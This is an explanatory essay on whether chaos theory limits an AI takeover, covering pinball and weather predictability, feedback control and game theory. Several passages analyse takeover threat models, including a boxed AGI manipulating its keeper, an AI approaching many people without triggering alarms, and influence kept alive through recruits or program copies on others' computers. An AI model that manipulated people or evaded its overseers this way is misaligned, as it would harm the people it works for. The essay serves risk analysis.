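# Predicting people and predicting chaotic physical systems: what an AI takeover would require

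## What is the argument, and what is it an answer to?

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain decisive control over human institutions against the will of the people in them. To carry out a plan, an agent needs some idea of what will follow from its actions. In chaotic systems such as the weather, small uncertainties about the present state grow exponentially, so exact long-range forecasts fail. Some writers infer that chaos also limits what a hostile AI could do. Others answer that a takeover would depend on influencing particular people and institutions over hours, days or weeks, and that people are far more predictable over such spans than a chaotic system is over the long range.

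### The claim that chaos limits intelligence

*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) makes a detailed case for the ceiling. Published by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of advanced AI, it questions the common assumption that a superintelligence would vastly outperform humans in virtually every domain. It uses "superintelligence" in a very strong sense, to mean something with unlimited cognitive ability, memory and computing power that still obeys the laws of physics. Nothing less intelligent could do what such a being could not.

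Heninger and Johnson were responding to the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who in 1814 imagined an intellect that knew every force in nature and the position of every object at one instant, and could therefore calculate the whole future. They left open whether the laws of nature are deterministic, as Laplace supposed, but objected that nobody ever knows the exact starting point. Instruments have finite precision, calculations carry numerical error, and at the smallest scales heat and quantum effects add noise. In most systems an approximate starting point still gives an approximately right forecast, but in a chaotic system it does so only for a limited time, after which more intelligence improves the forecast very little.

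In a companion page, AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), the two authors explained what this means for AI by comparing three games. Most people play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so no machine can be much better at it. Chess leaves a lot of room for improvement on human play, and computers have played above human level since 1997. In pinball, they argued, no player can plan the next shot if the ball will bounce more than a few times, a limit that Heninger (2023) derived for a simplified table in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*. A superintelligence's advantage over people therefore depends on how many important tasks are like chess and how many are like pinball.

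The argument connects chaos in physics to AI risk through the human brain, parts of which can behave chaotically. Heninger and Johnson thought it likely that this makes some important aspects of human behaviour inherently unpredictable. A person is easier to manipulate if you can predict how they will respond to anything they see or hear. If even a superintelligence sometimes cannot do this, they reasoned, it will have more trouble gaining "precise, long-term control" over anyone. On the companion page they considered an imagined technique in which the AI simulates its target's brain, tries out many messages on the simulation and then sends the one that worked. The technique fails if the simulation soon stops behaving like the person. They also said that they had not yet made an obvious empirical check, which was to look at the most effective brainwashing that humans have performed on each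 other.

They acknowledged limits to their claim, accepting that some human behaviour is clearly predictable some of the time, and that the statistics of a chaotic system can be predictable when its exact path is not. They also thought it unlikely that humans aided by narrow AI tools could effectively compete with a superintelligence, although the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman had drawn that stronger conclusion from a related argument.

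### The plan that begins with one odd remark

The sharpest language on the companion page is about a story that circulates among people who worry about AI. In the story, someone keeps an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with the full range of human intellectual abilities, "in a box", meaning that it can affect the world only by talking to its keeper. The AGI makes a remark that causes the keeper to use a slightly different tone of voice with the next person he or she meets. That change sets off a sequence of events too intricate for any human to follow, which ends with nanofactories that can kill everyone.

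AI Impacts called this sort of argument "ridiculous". The AI in the story acts once, and everything afterwards has to happen as it calculated. Eventually an event will depend on something chaotic, and the calculation will be useless from that point on. No increase in intelligence would fix this, because the missing information was not available when the AI spoke.

Heninger and Johnson did not present this argument as a refutation of AI risk in general. They had found no written example of the story and said they were relying on oral tradition. They added that it was not a crux for many people, meaning that few people who fear a takeover do so because they believe in the one-remark plan.

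### The reply

Many of the readers who responded to AI Impacts accepted the mathematics but denied that it had the claimed consequences. One commenter wrote that the AI "doesn't need to beat physics, it just needs to beat humans", and used pinball as an example. If the best human player never got tired, distracted or ill, they would win almost every competition without predicting a ball's path beyond the usual limit. Another remarked that people are already easy to manipulate and that plenty of ordinary humans are good at it, so any ceiling must lie above a level that already does harm. A third thought it would be crazy to expect forecasts of a specific person's exact thoughts and behaviour hours or days ahead, and that a capable planner would choose plans that do not need them. AI Impacts had conceded something close to this last point, noting that any intelligent being has a reason to prefer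 plans that involve less chaos.

Another, more general objection is that the chaos argument proves too much. If plans require prediction, and chaotic systems cannot be predicted and are everywhere, then humans should not be able to plan either, yet they build bridges and win wars. A defender of the ceiling has to add that humans have already found most of the world's regularities, leaving little for a better mind to exploit. On this view, the dispute is about how much predictable structure remains to be found, which chaos theory alone does not settle.

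The reply has no canonical text. Its parts are scattered through comments and short posts, and their writers did not all have the same argument in mind. Assembled into one line of reasoning, it has four premises:

1. Chaos limits exact long-range forecasts, for a superintelligence as for anyone else.
2. A takeover turns on what particular people and institutions do soon, within hours, days or weeks.
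3. People are predictable enough at that range for an AI to influence what they do.
4. The AI can observe the results of its actions and correct its errors along the way.

The conclusion is that chaos does not by itself prevent a takeover. This is much weaker than the claim that a takeover is likely, since an AI might fail for many reasons unrelated to chaos. The premises also depend on one another. An AI can make do with poor predictions if it can correct its errors quickly, but it needs very good ones if it gets only one attempt. If control over human institutions depends on events that play out over many years, predicting next week well may not help much.

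### Terms for testing it

The word "predictable" needs some care, because a prediction can be right and still be worth nothing. Imagine a colleague who eats lunch at noon every day. Anyone can foretell that she will do so tomorrow. A forecaster shows skill only by beating the baseline, the simple guess that a forecast must improve on, such as the historical average or "no change". One common measure of skill is

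skill = 1 − (error of the forecast ÷ error of the baseline),

which is 1 for a perfect forecast, 0 for one no better than the baseline, and negative for one that is worse.

The forecast horizon is how far ahead a prediction can be made before it is no better than the baseline. For weather, the natural baseline is the record of past weather at the same place and time of year. Heninger and Johnson put the horizon at about 10 days, after which large computer simulations do worse than a guess based on that record.

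Irreducible uncertainty is the part of a prediction error that no available data or reasoning could remove. A gambler who suspects that a die is loaded can throw it a thousand times and learn how often it lands on six. His guesses will improve and then stop improving, and the errors that remain are irreducible for him. Someone with a camera fast enough to film the die leaving the hand might reduce the errors further, so the limit depends partly on the data available to the observer.

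Predicting what one named person will do is prediction at the individual scale; predicting averages or shares across many people is prediction at the group scale. Suppose that each of 1,000 customers has a 30 percent chance of buying a coffee on a given morning, and that they decide independently. The café owner can expect about 300 sales, and on roughly two mornings in three the true number will fall within 15 of that. About any single customer she can do no better than guess "no", and she will be wrong 30 percent of the time. (If customers copy one another, the total becomes much harder to predict as well.)

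Steering a system means acting on it so that it ends up where one wants, whether or not anyone could have predicted what it would do if left alone. A driver in a gusty crosswind has no forecast of the gusts, but she keeps the car in its lane through feedback, by observing the result of each turn of the wheel and correcting the next one.

The usual measure of an attempt to influence people is the treatment effect, the average difference in outcome between people who receive an intervention and a control group who don't. Suppose a dental clinic sends a reminder to a randomly chosen half of its patients, and 90 percent of them turn up for their appointments, compared with 84 percent of the rest. The treatment effect is 6 percentage points. The clinic now knows that reminders work, but it can't tell which patients came because of one, and most of those who came would have come anyway. The treatment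 effect therefore describes the group, even if the clinic addresses each reminder to a patient by name.

### What would count for or against each premise

Both sides accept that chaos limits exact long-range forecasts. The evidence is that researchers can calculate or measure how fast errors grow in some systems, and that forecasts lose accuracy when expected. A method that predicted a chaotic system indefinitely from measurements of finite precision would disprove the limit. The open question is which systems the limit covers. AI Impacts acknowledged that it is hard to prove that a messy system with many variables is chaotic. Brains and markets are such systems.

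The claim that a takeover depends on what people do soon is about how power changes hands. It gains support if one can list the decisions that would determine who has control, such as who grants access to a computer system or who orders a shutdown, and if past seizures of power or large frauds depended on a few people acting within a few days. It loses support if control requires things that brief influence cannot secure, such as years of industrial construction or the lasting loyalty of people who have time to change their minds.

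Two kinds of evidence would test whether people are predictable enough. One is forecasts of what named individuals will do, made days ahead and scored against a baseline that assumes they follow their habits. The other is experiments that measure how a treatment changes what people do, as well as what they tell a researcher they believe. Success in predicting routine behaviour is weak support, since a takeover would need people to do unusual things, such as break a rule or ignore a warning. The strongest evidence against the premise would be studies in which researchers had rich data and good methods but barely beat the baseline, especially if adding more data had stopped improving the forecasts.

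How much predictability is enough depends on how many attempts the AI makes and what happens when one fails. If an AI approaches 50 people independently, with a 5 percent chance of success each time, the chance that at least one agrees is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 percent. But if each approach also carries a 5 percent chance that the person raises the alarm, the chance of getting through all 50 without an alarm is only about 8 percent.

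Much therefore depends on whether errors can be corrected. Engineers keep unstable machines steady with constant small adjustments, which is some evidence that they can be. If persuaders do better when they adapt to each answer, that would be further evidence. The counterexamples are situations in which feedback is late, misleading or absent. Some of the commenters who discussed chaos and control raised such cases. One suggested that if influence over a person needs constant renewal, a retreat into nature might be enough to end it. The same commenter pointed out that other agents make corrections too, and that opponents who watch more closely and react faster can cancel an intervention with much less intelligence than it took to design.

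## What does chaos make unpredictable, and how soon?

How far ahead anyone can forecast a chaotic system depends on how precisely they know its present state and how fast errors grow. Pinball is a good first example because a little trigonometry gives the growth rate.

### The pinball calculation

Heninger's calculation for AI Impacts simplifies the game to three round discs of radius R at the corners of an equilateral triangle, with a gap of length L between each pair. The table is flat and frictionless and the ball never slows down, so geometry alone determines its path. The player tries to keep the ball bouncing among the discs for as long as possible.

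Suppose the ball approaches a disc along a line that passes the centre at a distance b. It strikes the surface at an angle θ, where b = R sin θ, and rebounds along a line at an angle of 2θ to the one it came in on. Now imagine a second ball on a parallel path, a tiny distance db to one side. It strikes at an angle that differs by dθ = db/(R cos θ), so the two balls leave on paths that diverge by 2dθ. By the time they have crossed the gap to the next disc, they are at least 2L dθ apart. Since cos θ is never more than 1,

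new error ≥ (2L/R) × old error.

The new separation is the uncertainty going into the next collision, which magnifies it in the same way. After N bounces, the error has grown by a factor of at least (2L/R)ᴺ. Heninger used R = 2 cm and L = 5 cm, so the error grows by a factor of at least 5 per bounce.

An atom is about 10⁻¹⁰ metres across. Since 5¹² is about 244 million, an error of that size grows to about 2.4 cm after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a disc, so one ball could hit the centre of the next disc while the other missed it. Real launchers are much less precise, and the calculation leaves out any error in the ball's initial velocity.

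### From bounces to a general rule

The same reasoning works for any system in which small errors grow at a steady exponential rate. Call the initial error ε₀ and the growth rate λ. After a time t the error is ε₀ × e^(λt), and the forecast stops being useful when this reaches the largest error the forecaster can tolerate, Δ. Solving for t gives

horizon = ln(Δ/ε₀) / λ.

If Δ is the baseline's error, the formula gives the forecast horizon. The Lyapunov time, 1/λ, is how long an error takes to grow by a factor of e, or about 2.7. Some sources instead give the doubling time, which is about 0.69 times the Lyapunov time. In Heninger's pinball game, λ is ln 5, or about 1.6 per bounce, so the Lyapunov time is about 0.6 of a bounce. With an atom-sized initial error and a tolerance of 2 cm, the formula gives 11.9 bounces.

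The prediction horizon grows with the logarithm of precision, so even large improvements in precision extend it only a little. Measuring the initial state a million times more precisely adds ln 10⁶ / ln 5, or about 8.6 bounces. Doubling the 12-bounce horizon would take an initial error 200 million times smaller than an atom. Reducing the error's growth rate has a much larger effect, since halving it doubles the horizon.

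With a launcher accurate to a hundredth of a millimetre, the ball is predictable for between four and five bounces. Heninger accepted that a superintelligence might beat humans at predicting the ball after 8 bounces, by designing better cameras or machining the parts more precisely. By the formula, that would require a starting position accurate to about 50 nanometres.

Heninger also claimed that nobody could predict more than 12 bounces even in principle, because Heisenberg's uncertainty principle makes the velocity less certain as the position becomes more certain. This limit is too low for a pinball. The principle sets a minimum for the product of mass, position error and velocity error, and an 80-gram ball is so heavy that the effect is negligible when the position is known to the width of an atom. The effect becomes important nearer 10⁻¹⁷ metres, which would give a horizon of about 22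 bounces. Those ten or so extra bounces require knowing the position ten million times more precisely.

The formula describes an average. *Ein internes Vorhersagbarkeitsexperiment im Lorenz-Modell* (Ziehmann-Schlumbohm, Fraedrich and Smith, 1995) showed, using a simple weather-like model, that the average doubling time need not be typical, because predictability varies with the starting state. A forecaster who can recognise the more predictable states will sometimes be able to predict further ahead than the formula suggests.

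### "Chaotic" does not mean "soon"

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz (1975), whose work in the 1960s shaped the modern study of chaos, pointed out that the theory guarantees a chaotic system will eventually become unpredictable but does not specify how quickly. Finding a system's prediction horizon therefore requires measurements or models of that system.

Chaotic systems become unpredictable over very different timescales. A ball moving at one metre per second would complete Heninger's 12 bounces in about 0.6 seconds. The Lyapunov time is a day or two for weather, and is usually estimated at around 5 million years for the orbits of the inner planets. If astronomers knew the Earth's position to within 15 metres, then according to the formula the error would take about 115 million years to grow as large as the distance from the Earth to the Sun.

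AI Impacts guessed that the Lyapunov time for convection in the Earth's mantle, the slow churning of rock that drives earthquakes and volcanoes, is tens of millions of years. Chaos in the mantle therefore doesn't limit any forecasts people would care about. Earthquakes are still hard to predict, partly because conditions inside a fault are hard to measure and partly because rock breaks much faster than the mantle moves. So a failure to predict something doesn't by itself show that chaos is the reason.

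Chaos matters to a plan if the plan needs exact forecasts beyond the prediction horizon of the system it depends on. A space agency planning a mission ten years ahead can ignore the chaos in planetary orbits, but chaos is a problem for anyone who needs to know where a pinball will be in ten seconds.

### The limit of weather forecasting

Researchers have studied the prediction horizon of weather more than that of any other chaotic system. They usually estimate it by running a computer model from two or more very similar starting states and measuring how quickly the runs separate, a method that Lorenz (1982) described as common practice. Without knowing which starting state is the true one, forecasters can't tell which run to believe.

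*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the familiar two-week limit on weather prediction to a 1966 report by Charney and colleagues. They found that errors in an early global model doubled every five days and extrapolated the limit from that rate.

In pinball, better measurement always lets us predict a few more bounces. Lorenz (1969), in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*, argued that some fluids can't be predicted beyond a fixed time, however much we reduce the initial error, because errors grow faster at smaller scales. Suppose an error takes 4 days to spread from swirls of air 500 km across to swirls 1,000 km across, 2 days to spread from 250 km to 500 km, 1 day from 125 km to 250 km, and so on. However small the swirl in which the error starts, it reaches the 1,000 km swirls within 4 + 2 + 1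 + ½ + … = 8 days.

This holds only if small-scale motions carry enough energy. In Lorenz's model, with constants chosen to resemble the Earth's atmosphere, motions the size of a cumulus cloud could be predicted at most about an hour ahead, ordinary weather systems a few days, and the largest patterns a few weeks.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *What is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*, tested the idea with a much more realistic model, the 9 km global model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). They ran sets of ten 20-day forecasts from six starting dates in winter and summer. When the forecasts began with differences as large as the real uncertainty in the starting data, they became as different as randomly chosen weather after about 10 to 12 days. When the initial differences were a tenth as large, this took 14 to 15 days, so a tenfold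 gain in precision extended predictability by three to five days. Features under 200 km across became unpredictable much sooner, within 3 days.

To see what still better data would buy, they fitted the growth of errors to an equation that goes back to Lorenz:

dε/dt = (αε + β)(1 − ε).

Here ε is the error as a fraction of its maximum, α is the growth rate of errors in large weather systems, and β represents errors that keep arriving from small-scale processes such as thunderstorms. The factor (1 − ε) slows the growth as the forecast approaches guesswork. When ε is close to zero the αε term almost vanishes but β does not, so errors appear even after a perfect start. Solving the equation from ε = 0, the time until the error reaches a tolerated level ε* is

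T = ln[(αε* + β) / (β(1 − ε*))] / (α + β),

which is finite as long as β is greater than zero. Zhang and colleagues concluded that, if the equation holds, reducing the initial error below a tenth of its present size might extend forecasts by only hours or even minutes.

Their estimate covers day-to-day weather outside the tropics and assumes that the model represents the atmosphere well enough. *Reply to “Comments on ‘What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?’”* (2020) records that two other researchers, Žagar and Szunyogh, questioned the method and the experiments. Researchers also disagree about which errors matter most in practice. Durran and Gingrich (2014) found that errors in forecasts of two winter storms were largest at the longest wavelengths, and suggested that these large-scale errors may often limit regional forecasts more than errors spreading up from the smallest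 scales. If so, forecasters can still improve their forecasts by measuring large weather systems better, without tracking every small disturbance.

### What machine learning has changed

Since about 2022, neural networks have matched or beaten the best physics-based weather models on many measures for forecasts up to about 10 days ahead, using a tiny fraction of the computation. Developers train them on about 40 years of reconstructed past weather to predict the state of the atmosphere some hours later. The networks make longer forecasts by using each prediction as the starting point for the next.

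Vonich and Hakim make the boldest claim about the two-week limit. Using GraphCast, one of these networks, they adjusted the initial state for 732 starting times in 2020 to make the forecast match what had happened. The adjustments cut the average error at ten days by 86 percent. In 61 cases where they fitted the forecast to 32 days of weather, useful skill lasted 27.5 days and some detectable skill lasted 33.

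These were hindcasts, and the procedure needed the actual outcome to find the starting state. Because a tiny adjustment to the start of a chaotic model can change the result weeks later, the search may find a state that leads the model to the right answer without being closer to the true state of the atmosphere. Starting a different network, Pangu-Weather, from the adjusted states cut its error at four days by 21 percent, compared with 62 percent for GraphCast, so much of the benefit was specific to GraphCast.

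However, the adjustments were about the size of ordinary errors in weather data, and on average they formed a physically sensible pattern, a stronger circulation of air in the tropics. Vonich and Hakim took the results as evidence that the large-scale atmosphere is predictable for at least 30 days, but left open whether anyone could find such starting states in real time. Limited numerical precision also affected the experiment. With 32-bit arithmetic, they stopped tuning at 14 days because longer forecasts needed finer adjustments than 32-bit numbers could represent, and they had to switch to 64-bit arithmetic to go further.

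The networks also do not reproduce the atmosphere's error growth faithfully. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that very small initial errors grew much more slowly in the networks than in physics-based models. The networks were still chaotic, but they lacked the especially fast early growth that produces Lorenz's finite limit. The paper attributes this to training data that leave out small, fast motions. Pangu-Weather comes in versions that step forward 24, 6, 3 or 1 hour at a time. The 1-hour version came closest to the physics-based error growth, but it kept useful skill for only 2.0 days, compared with 9.3 for the 24-hour version.

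Part of that drop could come from the 1-hour version's mistakes, since it takes 24 times as many steps. A cleaner comparison used a toy system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones, whose equations are known exactly. Networks trained on all the variables at the finest time step reproduced the fast error growth, and were about seven times worse at forecasting the slow variables than networks trained on only those variables at longer intervals. Hassanzadeh and colleagues inferred that a network can learn the average effect of small motions on large ones without picking up the errors that small motions would add to the forecast.

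*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) examines four newer models that produce a range of possible forecasts instead of one. In all four, errors moved from smaller to larger scales, as theory predicts, but the paper concludes that the models reproduce the rapid early growth of small errors poorly. Its clearest case is NeuralGCM, a hybrid of physics and machine learning, whose forecasts began with very little spread at scales of about 400 km and failed to catch up. The evidence that newer models in general have this problem is weak, because the other three began with so much spread at that scale that there was little growth left to observe, and all the forecasts started on a single day in June 2021.

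Machine learning has not yet pushed real forecasts far past the old horizon. The 24-hour Pangu-Weather model reaches 9.3 days, close to the about 10 days that Zhang and colleagues reported for the best physics-based model. But machine learning has weakened the assumption that a forecaster must simulate a system in full detail to predict the parts that matter. That is relevant to people too, since predicting what someone will do need not involve predicting every neuron.

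### What stays predictable, and when even the odds fail

A chaotic system can be as predictable as any other within its horizon, and its long-run statistics may still be predictable beyond it. Suppose someone launches 10,000 balls at Heninger's discs and records how many times each one bounces before it escapes. If the table and the launcher stay the same, the next 10,000 balls should produce almost the same distribution, though nobody can predict how many times a particular ball will bounce.

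Meteorologists measure a forecast's skill against statistics of this kind, so a forecast that contains nothing else has no skill. It can still be useful. For example, an insurer can set premiums from the historical frequency of floods without knowing when the next one will come. Forecasters can sometimes beat the historical average far beyond two weeks by predicting averages over longer periods or larger areas. ECMWF has issued seasonal forecasts since 1997 and monthly ones since 2004, and reports skill beyond two weeks for suitably chosen quantities.

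Chaos may also affect only part of a system. A real pinball table has ramps that guide the ball along a regular path, and expert players score most of their points there.

The long-run odds are reliable only if the future resembles the record, and Heninger and Johnson described two kinds of chaos in which it may not. In non-stationary chaos, the statistics themselves change unpredictably over time. If some chaotic mechanism under the pinball table kept moving the discs, the distribution from yesterday's 10,000 balls might be wrong today, and collecting more old data would not help much. Forecasters can allow for changes that follow a known schedule, such as the difference in the odds of snow in London between January and July.

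In multistable chaos, a system can settle into different patterns of behaviour depending on how it starts. For example, a table might have two chambers, one crowded with discs and the other nearly empty, each with its own odds for how a ball will move. If a few chaotic bounces decide which chamber the ball enters, nobody can tell at launch which odds will apply. Once the ball is in a chamber, one look at the table is enough to tell. Non-stationary chaos is harder to deal with because each observation goes out of date.

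Showing that a system's statistics are chaotic is much harder than showing that its exact path is. AI Impacts made no strong claim about whether the human brain's statistics are chaotic.

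## Can something be steered or beaten without being predicted?

Heninger ended his pinball calculation by claiming that a player who can't predict what will happen can't plan a strategy that works consistently. The claim fails if an agent can do well without a long-range forecast. The agent might do this by correcting errors as they appear, as the driver in a crosswind does, or, when there is an opponent, by choosing a strategy that works whatever the opponent does.

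### Skill at pinball

Gwern Branwen, an essayist who writes about AI and statistics, objected in a comment on the pinball post. He accepted the arithmetic but said the conclusion about skill doesn't follow from the one about prediction, because the calculation leaves out the player. On a real table, professionals catch the ball on a flipper and aim it at a ramp that returns it to the flippers. Gwern says they can keep doing this until they are too tired to continue.

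Heninger had described the same technique but concluded from it that good players have to stay out of the chaotic parts of the table. Another commenter agreed with him that the answer is to avoid unstable processes rather than control them. Gwern replied that control usually means avoiding them.

The disagreement is partly about words, but Gwern is right that the calculation leaves out the player's ability to catch the ball and shoot again. A professional can hit the same ramp a hundred times by predicting only one shot at a time, as long as she predicts each one well, because each catch removes most of the error left by the previous shot. The 12-bounce limit applies to a different task, in which the player launches the ball among the discs and then leaves it alone.

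The idea is much older than this dispute. People often credit the mathematician John von Neumann with the ambition to predict all stable processes and control all unstable ones. The wording comes from a paraphrase that the physicist Freeman Dyson published in 1988, as Gwern acknowledges in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*. Von Neumann was thinking of the weather, and nobody has yet learned to steer a storm. Even a system that is very sensitive to small pushes can't be steered if nobody can observe it closely enough or push in the right place.

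### Why frequent corrections work

Suppose the error in some system doubles every day, starting from 1 unit. If a controller brings it back to 1 at the end of each day, it never exceeds 2. If she corrects it every third day, it reaches 8 before each correction, and if she leaves it for ten days, it reaches 1,024. The controller who acts daily doesn't know where the system would have been in ten days, but she only needs to know where it is now and what a push will do by tomorrow.

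More generally, if an error doubles every d days and the controller resets it to ε₀ every T days, then

largest error = ε₀ × 2^(T/d).

Gwern argued that speed of control, quality of prediction and power of intervention can substitute for one another, and the formula shows how the first two trade off. Suppose the controller can tolerate an error of 10 units. If each correction leaves an error of 1, she has to return at least every 3.3 days. If better instruments reduce that error to 0.1, she can wait 6.6 days. If she can come every day, each correction can leave an error as large as 5.

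The strength of her pushes also matters. Suppose she can remove at most 5 units a day. If she finds an error of 9, she cuts it to 4, it doubles to 8, she cuts it to 3, it doubles to 6, and she soon has it under control. If she finds an error of 11, she cuts it to 6, it doubles to 12, she cuts it to 7, it doubles to 14, and she never catches up. The limit is 10, twice her strongest push. A later correction therefore has to be larger, and it may come too late to work.

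Gwern's engineering example is the tokamak, a machine that holds extremely hot gas in place with magnets. The gas would escape within milliseconds if left alone. The control systems are fairly simple, but they act before disturbances can grow.

*The Predictioneer's Predicament* (2020) gives a human example. A baseball travels so fast, and nerves carry signals so slowly, that a batter has to swing at where the ball will be a moment later. People manage this without thinking. According to the essay, in everyday predictions like this one, very little time passes between the prediction and the action.

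This also settles an argument among the commenters about whether anyone can control a system beyond their ability to predict it. Each correction relies on a forecast of roughly what a push will do, but that forecast only has to reach as far as the next correction, however long the controller keeps the system on course.

### A vibrating pendulum and a nudged chaotic system

Sometimes a controller does not even need to observe the system. Gwern's example was Kapitza's pendulum, a rigid rod balanced upright on a pivot with a weight on top. Normally the rod falls over at the slightest disturbance. If a motor shakes the pivot up and down fast enough, the rod stays up, even though nothing measures which way it is leaning.

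It works because the rod leans slightly further when the pivot is at the top of its stroke than when it is at the bottom. At the top the pivot is accelerating downwards, which tends to straighten the rod. At the bottom it is accelerating upwards, which tends to tip the rod over. A rod that leans further responds more strongly, so the straightening effect is slightly larger in each cycle. For a rod of length L, and a pivot that moves a distance a either side of its midpoint at angular frequency ω, this effect outweighs gravity when

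a²ω² > 2gL,

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. In other words, the top speed of the pivot has to exceed the speed of an object dropped from the height of the rod. With a rod of 20 cm and a movement of 1 cm either way, about 32 shakes a second are enough.

An upright pendulum is unstable, but this alone does not make it chaotic. Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990), in *Controlling Chaos*, dealt with chaos proper. Their starting point was that a chaotic system typically contains infinitely many unstable periodic orbits, which are paths that would repeat for ever if nothing disturbed them. In Heninger's game, a ball bouncing back and forth along the line between the centres of two discs is on such a path. The smallest error makes it leave. But a system that wanders chaotically keeps passing close to its periodic orbits, and a controller can exploit this as follows:

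1. Record the system for a while. Measurements of a single variable can be enough, and the controller does not need to know the system's equations.
2. Find some of the repeating paths in the record and choose the most useful one.
3. Measure how fast small deviations from that path grow, and how far the path shifts when one adjustable setting changes slightly.
4. Wait until the system happens to pass close to the chosen path.
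5. Change the setting slightly, so that the growing part of the deviation is gone at the next pass, and repeat this whenever an error reappears.

The calculation in the last step is short. Let x be the deviation in the direction in which errors grow, λ the factor by which it grows between one pass and the next, and s the distance by which the nudge shifts the path. Then

next deviation = λ(x − s) + s,

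which is zero if s = λx/(λ − 1). If deviations double at each pass and the system is 0.01 units off, the controller has to shift the path by 0.02. She forecasts one pass ahead and never further.

Ott and colleagues tested the method on the Hénon map, a pair of simple equations that generate chaotic motion. They started the system from 128 random points and measured how long it wandered before they could capture it. The wait grew longer as they restricted the size of their nudges. For the version they used, their formula implies that nudges a tenth as large mean a wait about 15 times as long. When they added random noise, the system stayed near the chosen path most of the time, but occasionally a large disturbance threw it off, and it wandered until the controller could capture it again. The method doesn't work if such disturbances are frequent.

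Later in 1990, experimenters used the method on a real chaotic system. Without equations for its motion, they held it on either of two repeating paths and switched between them at will. Researchers have also shortened the wait for a system to reach the desired region by guiding it there. *The control of chaos*, a review of the field, covers methods for doing this, which it calls targeting.

Ott and colleagues pointed out that chaos can be an advantage when steering a system. If a system has settled into a stable cycle, small nudges change the cycle only slightly. A chaotic system offers many different paths, and the same small nudges can select any of them. The same sensitivity to small changes that ruins long-range forecasts lets small nudges steer the system.

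The method can select only from paths that the system already contains, so small nudges cannot make it do something entirely foreign to it. The 1990 version also does not apply directly to systems that conserve energy, such as Heninger's frictionless table. *Controlling Hamiltonian chaos* (1993) explains why and extends the method to them. At Heninger's three discs, every collision multiplies the error by at least 5, so Gwern went too far when he claimed that a system which is extremely sensitive in some places must be extremely insensitive in others.

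The 1990 method shows that some systems can be controlled even though nobody can predict them far ahead, but it isn't a recipe for controlling people. It depends on the system repeatedly returning to nearly the same state, so that the controller can measure what happens there. People have routines, but the occasions that would matter in a takeover may happen only once.

### What control of a person would require

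AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) accepts that people might be controllable even if they are unpredictable, and states two conditions for controlling any chaotic system. The controller must be able to send in signals of the same kind as the disturbances that the chaos amplifies, and must do so faster than the Lyapunov time, before the system has strayed too far.

The paper concludes that nobody can completely control a human brain. It cites measurements of brain activity during epileptic seizures, in which uncertainty doubled every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, and infers that a controller would have to intervene more than once a second. If the chaos also amplifies the random motion of atoms inside the brain, the corrections would have to be atom-sized and applied inside the skull. Someone who can only talk to a person can't intervene that often or make such corrections.

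The conclusion depends on whether uncertainty spreads all the way from atoms to behaviour. AI Impacts noted that if some intermediate level, such as the firing of neurons, is not chaotic, then the atomic noise averages out there. The disturbances that matter would then come mainly from a person's surroundings, and an outsider can potentially control those. AI Impacts thought an unbroken chain of chaos was likely in at least some important part of the brain, some of the time, but could not show it. The seizure figures are weak evidence about ordinary decisions, because a seizure is an abnormal state and, according to AI Impacts, researchers disagree about whether normal brain activity is chaotic at all.

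Influencing a person also takes far less than complete control of their brain. A receptionist who wants a visitor to sign the guest book can ask him, and ask again if he walks past. The outcome she cares about is coarse, words are the right kind of signal, and she can see whether they worked in time to try something else. Finding out whether an AI could get people to do less ordinary things in the same way requires evidence about people, rather than measurements of how fast errors grow in neurons.

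The commenter who suggested a retreat into nature saw that even this modest influence can fade once contact is lost. In the example of the doubling error, keeping the error below 2 for a year gives a controller only a good starting point. If she then loses access for ten days, she will find the error at 1,024.

A rival can also undo a controller's work. Suppose one controller pushes a system towards her target once a day, and a second pushes it back towards his once an hour. The system will spend about 23 hours of every day near his target. The commenter added that people can make themselves harder to steer by basing some decisions on random numbers that the other side cannot influence. That works against an opponent who has to anticipate the decision, but less well against one who can wait and react to it.

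The same commenter saw two ways round the obstacle. An intervention can disable the other controllers, or it can leave behind something that makes its own corrections and keeps working towards the goal after contact ends, such as a recruit who believes in the cause or a copy of a program running on someone else's computer. Defenders of the one-remark plan might appeal to the second, but it changes the plan a good deal, because the remark would then have to recruit someone who could deal with whatever happened next instead of setting off an exact chain of events.

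### Playing so that no opponent can gain

Feedback requires an agent to see what is happening and react. In some contests, a player needs to do neither. In matching pennies, for example, two players each secretly choose heads or tails and then reveal their choices. The first player wins 1 from the second if the choices match and loses 1 to the second if they differ.

Suppose the first player chooses heads with probability q and the second with probability p. The first player's average winnings per round are

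(2q − 1)(2p − 1).

If q is one half, the first bracket is zero, so the average is zero whatever the second player does. Even a superintelligence with a perfect model of her habits could not change that average, provided that her choices are truly random and it can't see them in advance.

A player who uses the 50/50 mix also can't expect to profit. Suppose the second player chooses heads 60 percent of the time. If the first player knows this, she can choose heads every time and win 0.2 a round on average. To do that she has to predict him, and she would need to watch about 100 rounds to tell his habit reasonably clearly from the luck of a fair coin. She also risks losing 1 every round if he notices her strategy and switches to tails.

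Game theorists call a set of strategies a Nash equilibrium if no player can do better by changing only their own. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player who uses an equilibrium strategy, such as the 50/50 mix, cannot lose on average as long as the rules favour neither side or the players take turns in the better position (Brown and Sandholm, 2019).

In matching pennies, an equilibrium player can't win on average either. In more complicated games she can, because opponents have ways to make outright mistakes. For example, a version of matching pennies could let a player refuse to choose and pay the other player a penalty of 1. Someone who plays 50/50 would collect that penalty whenever a confused opponent refused, without having to predict the refusal.

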